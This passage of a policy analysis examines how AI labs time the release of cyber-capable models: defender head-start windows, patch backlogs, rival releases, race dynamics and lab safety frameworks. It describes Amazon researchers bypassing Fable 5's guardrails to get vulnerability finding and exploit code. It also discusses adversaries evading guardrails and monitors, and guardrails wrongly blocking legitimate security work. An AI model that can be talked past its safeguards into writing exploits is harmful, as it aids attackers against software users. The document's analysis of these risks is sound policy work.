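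Not every unfixed flaw leads to an attack. VulnCheck attributed 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Most of the backlog may be harmless, or attackers may not yet have had a model good enough to find it. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a great deal for a lab about to end a window.

Ordinary repair times are long compared with the gaps between model releases. The 63-day average repair time that Landolt and colleagues took from Edgescan's 2025 report equals the time between the releases of Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Edgescan later found that construction companies took 123 days. At that rate, a flaw reported on the day of one release would still be open when the next model arrived, and would be fixed only shortly before the one after that.

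Organisations can move much faster for a single emergency, but they can't treat a thousand flaws as emergencies. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that in October the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind a large share of websites. The patch had been out for five days by then. According to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, the network company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks rise from thousands before the announcement to hundreds of thousands within two hours of it. Organisations on unsupported versions had no patch to install, and CISA advised them to take the systems offline.

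Some firms are adding capacity to fix software flaws. IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 flaws in Java libraries and adapt each fix to the older versions that customers still run, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). Customers can therefore use a fix without first upgrading the library, which removes one of the main reasons for delay. But the firms haven't named the libraries or said how serious the flaws were, and anyone outside the programme has to wait for the public release.

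Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that AI companies can help with only part of this problem. They say models are good at finding flaws and writing patches, but it is harder to make sure the patches work and to install them on fragile systems that have to run all day. If they are right, better models will speed up finding flaws and writing patches but do little to speed up installation.

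### Gold Eagle

The US government responded to the backlog with Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July 2026. It is meant to collect findings from government and industry, check them, reduce duplicate scanning and tell defenders what to fix first. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. CISA and the Treasury have since added software that screens reports and removes duplicates before they enter CISA's existing disclosure system, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes.

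Participation in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them. The legal protections for companies that share vulnerability information were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

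Experts Geller (2026) consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, though they saw some value in help setting priorities. Practitioners in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* worried that unchecked reports would make the problem worse, and that one large database of unfixed flaws would attract state hackers. One of them, Joshua Copeland, wanted minimum standards of evidence, independent validation and extra weight for flaws under active attack.

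Removing duplicate reports will probably help less than setting good priorities. VulnCheck counts about 1,650 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, so removing them all would shorten that queue by only 4.4%. The share may be higher once several labs send in reports on the same code. Neither the launch announcement nor CISA's later one gives the number of flaws fixed, so a lab can't yet plan a shorter window on the assumption that Gold Eagle will speed up repairs.

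### Will the lab keep its promise?

In the release game, the lab commits to a window and sticks to it. Commey also assumes that the lab can commit to its announced timing. In reality, a lab can change its mind partway through and may have good reason to.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want people to build on a flood plain. It can announce that it won't pay for flood defences, but once people live there, protecting them is worth the money, so people who foresee this build anyway.

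A lab can face the same temptation. Suppose it promises 24 weeks so that its partners will hire staff and start on the difficult repairs. Once they have done so, by week 12, the lab can release the model early and avoid another 12 weeks of delay, which would lose 0.6 units at the usual rate. Partners who believed the promise would have been better off with an honest promise of 12 weeks. Partners who expect the early release will plan for 12 weeks from the start and choose quick fixes over thorough ones.

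A rival's release can also give a developer more reason not to wait. Changing the plan in response is not time inconsistency in the strict sense, because circumstances have changed, but partners may find it hard to tell a good reason from an excuse.

Repeated releases give the lab a reason to keep its word, because it will need its partners' trust again. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out this idea for central banks that promise low inflation. For a lab whose partners would never trust it again, the condition is:

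Gain from ending early ≤ v × δ/(1 − δ)

Here v is the value to the lab of the partners' trust at each later release, and δ is the weight the lab gives the next release compared with this one. With nine weeks between releases and Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, δ is 0.94, so the right-hand side is about 16 times v.

| Situation | Value of trust per release needed to outweigh a gain of 0.6 | Equivalent in weeks of delay |
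|---|---|---|
| Partners never trust the lab again | 0.04 | Less than 1 |
| Partners distrust the lab for one release, then forgive it | 0.64 | 13 |
| Partners never trust the lab again, but each release has a 50% chance of being the last that matters | 0.67 | 13 |

Frequent releases make the promise easier to keep, since a lab that breaks it soon faces the consequences. The last row is less encouraging, because a lab that expects other companies' public models to make its windows pointless before long has little future trust to protect. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, which is only three to six releases at one every nine weeks.

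If everyone knew which release would be the last, the lab would have no reason to keep its promise at that release, so it would have none at the one before, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) showed that a reputation can last for much of a finite series if others aren't sure what kind of player they face. A lab's partners are unsure in this way, so the lab can still have a reason to keep its promise in the early releases. That reason is weakest near the end, when several labs are racing to release and defenders may need the promise most.

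A lab's reputation also depends on making promises that outsiders can check. Anthropic never gave a date for general access to Mythos-level cyber capabilities. When it first previewed the model, Axios reported, it made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. It released Fable 5 only a week after writing that it knew of no developer with such safeguards. The release is compatible with that statement because Fable 5 blocks the most dangerous work, but outsiders could not have known on 8 June how close Anthropic was to meeting its condition. A lab earns little trust by keeping a promise like this because it is so hard to break.

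### What one release teaches about the next one's guardrails

A series of releases lets a lab improve its safeguards between models. Goel reports that by November Anthropic claimed Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those of version 5.1 and blocked harmless work less often. Goel gives no figures, but the claim fits Anthropic's plan for Fable 5, which was to make the safeguards robust first and more precise later.

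Reducing false alarms can matter as much to defenders as extending the window by a few days. In the worked example, the two sides were level when guardrails sent 90% of an adversary's requests and a third of an unvetted defender's requests to the older model. If the next release cut the defender's share to a tenth, the defender would need 10.4 rounds against the adversary's 10.9 and would lead by about four days.

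A lab has reason to release a guarded version early in the series. If it embargoes the model instead, it learns only from its own testers, and its first public release is a stronger model.

But adversaries also learn from each release. Someone who bypassed one version's guardrails will try the same method on the next, and the lab has no reason to fix a bypass it never noticed. The lab also learns least from earlier releases about the abilities that are new in the next model. Two releases without known incidents are decent evidence that the guardrails handle familiar attacks, but they don't show that a more capable third model will be as safe with the same guardrails.

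### Choosing the length, the overlap and the end

A lab should base the length of a window on how long it takes to protect the products that the selected defenders maintain, including the time to install fixes. It can measure this during one release and use the result for the next. The lab should then decide whether the new model needs a window at all by how much it improves on the best public model. If version 5.2 finds much the same flaws as version 5.1, another 24 weeks would add delay but little protection, so both versions could share version 5.1's end date. If version 5.2 finds a new class of flaw, defenders need more time for that class.

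When the windows for successive models overlap, a sensible default is to withhold no more than one generation in full at a time, and to use guardrails for any longer restriction on a model's cyber abilities. The older model should leave its window first unless the flaws it can find are still largely unfixed. If the backlog grows from one release to the next, funding reviewers and maintainers will usually help more than extending the window, because extra time helps only if someone is working through the backlog.

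The lab then has to decide what ends the window.

| What ends the window | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Everyone can plan for it and see whether the lab kept it | It arrives even if few users have the patches |
| A patching milestone | It follows the protection that defenders have in place | Slow partners can prolong their exclusive access, and the lab can interpret the milestone to suit itself |
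| A milestone, with an earliest and a latest date | It responds to progress but has limits that outsiders can check | The lab has to collect data on installation, which few vendors publish |

If a release depends only on a milestone, partners don't face the pressure that a disclosure deadline puts on vendors, and they have a commercial reason to keep the better model to themselves for longer. Setting a latest date for the release restores that pressure.

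Suppose a lab promises that the window will end when 80% of machines have the patches, but no earlier than week 12 and no later than week 24. At the rates in the worked example, coverage would reach 80% in week 19 on average. If users took twice as long to install patches, coverage would be about 76% in week 24, and the window would end that week anyway. The lab could reserve the right to one short extension for a named product, as Project Zero does for vendors.

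The milestone should cover a fixed list of flaws, such as the critical ones that partners confirm in the first month. If it covered every known flaw, each new model would add to the list and the window might never end. Someone other than the lab and its partners should judge whether the milestone has been reached, because the lab gains if the window ends early and the partners gain if it ends late.

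## Allowing for what other labs do

A lab can lose control of its planned windows if another lab releases a comparable model first, because attackers then no longer need the model the first lab is withholding. A lab that expects a competitor to overtake it also has less reason to wait.

### A rival's release during the window

Commey's formula for the chance that a window succeeds can include a rival, whose expected release simply adds to the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. If a lab expects a comparable public release in six months on average, that adds 2 per year to Commey's illustrative 0.95:

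Chance of success = 2.5/(2.5 + 2.95) × (1 − e^(−(2.5 + 2.95) × 168/365)) = 0.42

Without the rival, the same 168-day window has a 0.58 chance of success. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Average time until a rival's comparable release | 84-day window | 168-day window | 336-day window | 168-day window, with defenders deploying twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival added | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
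| 12 months | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 3 months | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

When a rival is about six months away, doubling the window from 168 days adds only 0.04 to the chance of success, while doubling the speed of deployment adds 0.19. A lab with close competitors should therefore focus on helping partners ship fixes early, because a rival's release may cut a long window short.

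The 0.42 is slightly too low because the calculation includes some releases twice. Commey's 0.95 already covers releases by competitors, along with theft, leaks and other routes. If all of the 0.95 came from competitors, the correct total would be 2 and the chance of success would be 0.49, so the correct chance is between 0.42 and 0.49.

The formula also treats a rival's release as equally likely on any day, but a lab may have a better idea of the date. If the lab were sure the release would come on day 183, the 168-day window would keep its 0.58 chance. If it were sure of day 122, the chance would be 0.50.

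A rival's release also gives defenders a better model, and the formula does not include this benefit. The worked example shows how much of the head start remains if the rival's model is as capable as Mythos Preview and has no guardrails.

| When the rival releases | Adversary's average time to an exploit | Selected defender's average time to a patch | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds | Adversary, by 3.1 |
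| After 2 weeks | 7.7 | 10.2 | Adversary, by 2.5 |
| After 6 weeks | 9.0 | 10.2 | Adversary, by 1.1 |
| After 12 weeks | 10.4 | 10.2 | Defender, by 0.3 |
| Never | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 |

The selected defender draws level only if the rival lab waits about 11 weeks before releasing. If the rival releases after two weeks, defenders outside the programme also speed up, from 13.2 rounds to 10.7, but the adversary's lead over them grows from 1.5 rounds to three.

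A rival's release also makes the rest of the window less valuable to the lab. It reduces the new model's advantage over what adversaries already have, and it probably means the lab loses more sales by delaying, because customers can now buy from the rival.

### The launches of April 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week later and released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

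GPT-5.4-Cyber did little to end Anthropic's window, because OpenAI gave the model only to users it had vetted. To use it, an adversary would have had to pass the vetting or borrow an account. GPT-5.5 did more to end the window because anyone could use it.

AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step simulated attack in three of ten runs, while a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six. With so few runs, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 was weaker.

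The three successes measure what the model could do in AISI's test. They indicate an ordinary customer's chances only if AISI tested GPT-5.5 with its public guardrails on, which can't be determined from the figure alone. The standard version refused some security work that OpenAI allowed verified defenders to do.

Anthropic's lead in raw ability therefore lasted little more than two weeks, but GPT-5.5's release didn't automatically give attackers the use of that ability. In the worked example, guardrails that send 90% of an adversary's requests to an older model preserve most of the delay that a window provides. If GPT-5.5's guardrails worked that well, its release ended defenders' head start only against the mostly sophisticated attackers who could get round them.

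At a rate of 2 per year, the chance of a comparable release within 16 days is only about 8%. One early release is a reason to suspect that launches cluster, though it doesn't refute the six-month assumption. Labs buy similar hardware, hire from the same group of researchers and can bring a launch forward when a competitor announces something. Commey's model assumes that no shock speeds up several routes together, so it would underestimate the risk of two or three releases in a month.

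### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models threaten a window more than hosted rivals do, because users can remove the guardrails from open weights. Commey reports a July 2026 AISI estimate that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

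Counting from 7 April, a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. A 168-day window would end on 22 September, near the middle of that range. But Mythos Preview was a larger step than most releases, so an open equivalent may take longer than the typical lag. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, was still well behind the strongest US models on long attacks in NIST's tests.

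Commey notes some weaknesses in the estimate. AISI hasn't published a model-by-model breakdown of the 2025 figures, so outsiders can't check how fast the lag is shrinking. Its evidence on long attacks comes from only a few simulated networks, and AISI considers that evidence weaker than its results on 70 shorter tasks.

The lag measures the gap between two release dates, so a lab also shouldn't treat it as the time an attacker needs to get the capability. An attacker who steals a model, borrows an account or buys resold access doesn't have to wait for an open release. Others may need much longer than the lag, because after downloading an open model they still have to find enough processors, remove any guardrails and learn to run the model as part of an attack.

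A lab may get almost no warning of a rival's open release. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published the weights on the day they announced the models, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing it. Commey chose these releases as illustrations, so they don't show what is typical, but a lab that waits for a rival's announcement before planning its response could easily be too late.

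### Why a close rival makes a lab less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. The probability that the winning team's AI is safe equals that team's level of precaution.

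A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's ability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader then takes this level of precaution, up to a maximum of 1:

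Leader's precautions = Δ/e

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. The second team will cut precautions to overtake the leader, until winning recklessly is no better for it than letting the leader win more safely. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, this process stops when the leader's AI has a 40% chance of being safe. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, that chance falls to 20%.

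*Racing to the precipice* also concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about rivals can increase it too, because a team that sees a close rival knows how much caution it must give up to win.

A small lead leaves a lab little time for precautions when releasing a model, much as it does when building one. A defenders-first window is one such precaution, and a lab with a ten-week lead can't hold a 24-week window without letting someone else release first.

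Other parts of the race model fit release decisions less well. In the race, a disaster ruins the winner too, which gives every team some reason for care. Cyberattacks mostly harm other people, so labs have less reason for care when they release a model. The race also has only one winner, whereas a lab that releases second can still sell its model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that entering later can even be an advantage, because a company can learn from the first entrant's research and from how customers respond. The paper also suggests that AI development may be a race to stay ahead, with no finishing line.

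Information about a rival's progress could make a lab more or less willing to delay a release. A lab can confidently complete its waiting period if it learns that its rival is a year behind, but it may stop waiting if it learns that the rival will launch next week.

### Why one lab is enough

Even labs that care only about the public good may, as a group, release models too early. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because the agent who most overestimates the benefits will go ahead.

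Suppose releasing a capability publicly would do more harm than good, and five labs could each release it. If each lab has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten labs, it is 89%.

These figures assume that the labs make independent mistakes. But labs read the same research and use some of the same outside testers, so they will make some of the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 20%. Shared evidence therefore reduces the curse, but it also makes agreement among labs weaker evidence that they are right.

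The argument applies almost unchanged to open weights, since nobody can recall them and one release makes them available to everyone. It applies less well to a hosted model with safeguards, because the lab can still tighten its limits. Commercial motives make the problem worse than in the paper's example, since a lab may release a model even when it suspects that waiting would be better for the public.

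A lab following a principle of conformity gives weight to what the other labs would decide. If release required at least three of the five labs to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 67% to about 6%. But the rule would also block good releases. If a release would benefit everyone and each lab had only a 40% chance of seeing that, the release would happen 92% of the time without the rule and only 32% of the time with it.

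*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a fair objection to applying the principle to everything a lab does. It is weaker for open weights with strong attack capabilities, because a lab that wrongly holds back can still publish a month later, but it can't undo a mistaken release.

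### Who has most reason to publish weights

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a lab in a race gains by making its model open. Each lab wants to maximise its lead over its best competitor. Openness helps a lab because outsiders improve the model and the lab's reputation attracts staff, but it also lets competitors learn from the work. If the other labs' choices stay fixed, a lab gains from opening its model when this condition holds:

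Lab's own gain from openness > increase in its best competitor's position

Imagine three labs at positions 100, 90 and 70. If the last lab opens its model, it might gain 4 points while the leader, which has little to learn from it, gains 1, so the gap between them closes by 3 points. If the leader opens its model, it might also gain 4 points, but the second lab could gain 8. The leader keeps its model closed because its lead would shrink by 4 points.

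*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different economic model, in which a bigger quality lead over open alternatives makes a firm more likely to stay closed. A leading lab should therefore watch the labs behind it at least as closely as its nearest competitor, because trailing labs may gain from giving away what the leader is trying to withhold.

Mladenovic and colleagues study choices during development, but their condition can also apply to a finished AI model if publishing it still attracts outside contributions and reveals methods. Their measure of social benefit doesn't transfer, because it adds up the labs' scientific progress and leaves out misuse. The outcome they rank best could therefore be very harmful if the AI model being released writes exploits.

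### What labs' own rules say about rivals

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks both allow for what competitors do. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

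Under its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These terms may change, because Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

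Both companies have a reasonable argument, since withholding a model prevents less harm once attackers have an equivalent. A rule that ignored what other labs do could put the most careful lab at a disadvantage without making anyone safer.

The danger is that each lab treats the others' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic's condition permits less caution when the lead is small, which is close to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. If two labs are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause. OpenAI's clause could also start a chain in which one lab relaxes a safeguard and a second cites that decision when it relaxes its own. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's should slow this down, provided someone outside the company can compare the two.

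Neither clause sets the length of a defenders-first window. A lab could add its own rule that distinguishes between types of rival release. Under that rule, a rival's restricted programme wouldn't affect the window, a guarded public model would lead to a review, and open weights with comparable attack capabilities would normally end it.

### What would make it worthwhile to wait

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, describe responsible development as a collective action problem. Companies would all prefer that everyone took care, but each gains by cutting corners. The same structure fits a decision about whether to hold a window. Suppose that a lab values the four possible outcomes as follows:

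| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | 3 | 0 |
| Lab releases early | 4 | 1 |

The lab gains one point by releasing early, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both release early and each gets 1 point, although each could have had 3.

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation between companies more likely: trust that the other company will cooperate, a larger gain when both do, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other's restraint, and a larger loss when nobody cooperates. Cooperation is harder between close competitors, mainly because each can gain more by defecting. It is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, since each can respond to what the other did last time.

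In the example, the lab prefers to release early even if it is certain that the rival will wait, so trust alone doesn't help. Suppose a penalty reduces the payoff for breaking a shared waiting window from 4 to 2. The lab then gains by waiting if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to wait. If a fund also adds half a point to the payoff of any lab that waits alone, that threshold falls to 33%.

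Labs could agree on tests for when a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, and on what counts as comparable. They could then match their windows so that no company loses customers because it waited. Matching works only if the agreement covers most of the likely releases. If rivals are expected to make 2 releases per year and an agreement cuts that rate by three-quarters, the 168-day window's chance of success rises from 0.42 to 0.53, close to the 0.58 it had without the added rival.

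The remaining quarter could easily come from abroad. Commey observes that US chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained. China's government also promotes international open-source communities, so Chinese labs would have reason to stay out of an agreement designed in Washington.

If a lab were liable for harm caused by an early release, it would have less to gain from breaking a window. In the example, a penalty of 1.5 points for every early release would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. But victims would struggle to prove that an attacker used one particular model, especially when several were available. Askell and colleagues add that a company can lose only as much as it is able to pay, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

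**Payment for delay.** In the release game, the lab accepts a loss of 1.2 units from a 24-week window because it counts the defenders' gain of 3.48 units as its own. A real lab that counted less than about a third of that gain would prefer immediate release to a 24-week window. If it counted a fifth of the gain, a payment of about 0.5 units would make it indifferent between the two.

Landolt and colleagues recommend work on incentives of this kind as the next step but don't design any. The main difficulty is that only the lab knows what delay costs it. It could exaggerate the cost, or describe an ordinary model as dangerous to be paid for waiting. A safer scheme would pay for things outsiders can check, such as free access for maintainers or fixes shipped during the window.

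A government can require every lab in its jurisdiction to meet the same conditions, so that none gains an advantage over domestic rivals by following looser ones. Askell and colleagues warn that companies can relocate and that regulators may not understand the technology well enough to set good rules. Industry schemes seem to work better when a regulator supports them. Askell and colleagues contrast Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which experts generally consider more successful. The nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor companies and impose meaningful penalties.

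The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no such penalties. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

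The accord could still build trust if the auditors check what labs promise about releases and publish what they find. But its controls and auditors don't set a common release schedule, and Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the labs most likely to publish the weights of a substitute model, didn't sign it.

### The limits that competition law sets

Companies that agree with each other to delay products may be breaking competition law, even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the US Supreme Court rejected that argument. A private agreement among labs to hold every strong model for 24 weeks would be open to a similar challenge, because customers would have less choice and might pay more.

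Askell and colleagues stress that cooperating on safety doesn't mean companies stop competing on research. Sharing tests, reports of misuse and descriptions of safeguards probably carries much less legal risk than sharing launch dates or prices. Each lab can also announce its own window and decide independently whether to follow another lab's example.

If the labs need a common date, a government should set it or give them explicit legal protection. US companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a planned agreement, although a review that takes months is little use for a 24-week window.

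### The case for letting labs compete

A lab with the only model of its kind decides which defenders can use it and what they pay. Commey warns that the lab can also profit from restricting access, whether or not that gives defenders a useful head start. *Open Sourcing GPTs* adds that a firm with a wide lead may want to make the open-source community less effective, which would slow its open rivals. Competitors limit how long a lab can profit from calling its restrictions a safety measure.

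Competition also brought more defenders into the access programmes in 2026. OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of users while Project Glasswing had only about 50 members, so a British bank or volunteer maintainer left out by one company could apply to the other. Anthropic later opened its merged programme to applicants too, although how much OpenAI influenced that decision can't be known.

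Several models may also protect software better than one. OpenAI's newest security model found additional flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had searched it with Mythos Preview. Hugging Face could use another lab's open model when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems.

These are good reasons to oppose a general agreement to slow releases, but much weaker reasons for a lab to remove its guardrails because a competitor has. Defenders benefit from a second access programme even if both labs require identity checks for their strongest attack capabilities, while opportunistic adversaries benefit most when one lab drops those checks.

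Labs could therefore coordinate on a narrow set of minimum restrictions. If a model reached an agreed level of attack capability on a shared test, for example, they might wait for a period set by a government before releasing its weights or offering public access without guardrails. They could still compete to give defenders access sooner, charge them less and build guardrails that interrupt legitimate work less often.

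## Checking the policy after release and changing it

A lab chooses its windows, tiers and guardrails using estimates, many of them poor. Once people are using the model, the lab can measure some of what it had to guess and adjust the policy. It should decide before release what to measure and which results would make it act, because afterwards it will be tempted to count almost any result as a success.

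### What to measure

The most useful measure is the time from the day a defender gets the model to the day users have installed a patch. The lab should record each stage separately (confirming a flaw, reporting it, shipping a patch and installing it), because delays at different stages need different remedies. It also has to count unfixed flaws. If partners report 100 flaws and fix 12 of them in 30 days on average, the 30-day figure leaves out the 88 that still have no patch. Most flaws in Anthropic's patch counts for open-source projects are also unpatched.

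Even when repairs are fast, many systems can remain unprotected, so a lab should also estimate what share of exposed systems has the patches and list the widely used products that none of its selected defenders maintain.

The lab needs to know how often its guardrails block legitimate work and how long it takes to get a block lifted. Fifty ten-minute blocks delay a team about as long as one block that lasts a working day, but the long one could come in the middle of an attack. Anthropic has published a list of tasks that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should normally allow, including debugging, log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering. By the company's definition, blocks on that work are usually errors, so it could publish an error rate for each task.

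Misuse is harder to count, because a rise in detected cases can mean more attackers or a better monitor. The lab can tell which by having testers secretly run abusive accounts. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 test accounts and also finds 30 real abusive accounts, there are probably about 50 real ones in total. That estimate is too low if real attackers hide better than testers.

The lab can track substitutes by running its own capability tests on each new rival model. Commey recommends recording when a developer announces a model, opens hosted access and publishes the weights, and when a particular group can actually use it. This last date matters most but is the hardest to observe.

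The lab can use these measurements to change a policy while a window is still open. At Commey's illustrative deployment rate, 44% of selected defenders would have protection in place after 12 weeks. If the lab surveyed defenders then and found only 20%, the implied average deployment time would be 376 days instead of 146, and a 168-day window would have about a 0.30 chance of success instead of 0.58. The lab would then have a good reason to pay for more reviewers at week 12. However, a 30-day approval process alone would reduce the expected share to 31%, so the lab would need a second survey to distinguish late starts from slow repairs.

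### What labs publish so far

Commey lists six quantities that are needed to decide whether to release a model and that nobody has measured. Some published numbers approximate them, but no lab appears to publish any of the six in full.

| Unmeasured quantity | Closest public figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time for sophisticated adversaries to get an adequate substitute by any route | AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks | Theft, leaks and borrowed accounts |
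| Time and cost for different defenders to get a substitute they can legally use | Published prices and subsidies | Waiting times, rejected applications and the cost of running a model |
| Time from access to working protection | Anthropic's count of patched flaws and OpenAI's count of accepted patches | When users installed the patches |
| Number of attackers who depend on easy public access, and the harm they do | Labs' reports of misuse they have found | Cases they missed, and what those attackers would have done without the model |
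| Extra protection from wider participation, and the relative cost of attack and defence | Mosk's comparison of firms with and without Mythos Preview | The effect of admitting many smaller defenders |
| Chance that guardrails block legitimate work, time to an override, and whether sensitive files can stay with the defender | Anthropic's figure of under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, and OpenAI's test of its monitor | Rates for everyday security work, and override times |

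Labs could fill some of these gaps from their own records. They presumably know when each member applied for access, when the lab approved the application and how long each appeal took. Commey argues that without such records, nobody can distinguish a real head start from privileged access that never led to protection.

### Events that should reopen the decision

Commey recommends stating in the original release decision what would reopen it. Any of these events should trigger a review before the next generation of models: new foreign open weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed guardrails, or a failure to deploy promised protection.

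Labs had several reasons to review their release policies in 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, DeepSeek V4-Pro made long attack runs much cheaper, and most of the flaws that Anthropic disclosed to open-source projects still had no known patch by November.

Commey doesn't specify how large a cost reduction or how long a delay should count. A lab could set its own thresholds, such as an open model completing half the tasks that adversaries weren't meant to be able to do during a window, or fewer than 30% of partners shipping patches halfway through it. Since Anthropic has been releasing models about every ten weeks, its reviews would have to be quick.

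These events should lead to a review instead of an automatic change, because the right response isn't always obvious. For example, new open weights make it less useful to withhold a comparable model, but they also make it more urgent for defenders to have a good one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A government order forced Anthropic to make its most drastic policy change of 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's guardrails and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report and on 12 June placed both models under export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology.

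The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

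On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 19 days.

Little of the government's reasoning is public. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, but the description of its concern comes from Anthropic. The company understood that officials were worried about a possible bypass, and said on 12 June that it had received no detailed written support for their position. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the directive cited national security. It also quotes a 26 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, but it quotes nothing about how dangerous the government thought the bypass was.

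Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested on the exploit demonstration succeeded, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work within Fable 5's safety margin.

If Anthropic is right, attackers gained nothing from the bypass that they couldn't get elsewhere. But the company had an interest in that conclusion, and although weaker models could find these flaws, the same method might have got Fable 5 to find harder ones. The government therefore had some reason to act before anyone had run the tests. Its reason for suspending Mythos 5 is less clear, because the reported weakness was in Fable 5's guardrails and the approved users of Mythos 5 already had looser limits.

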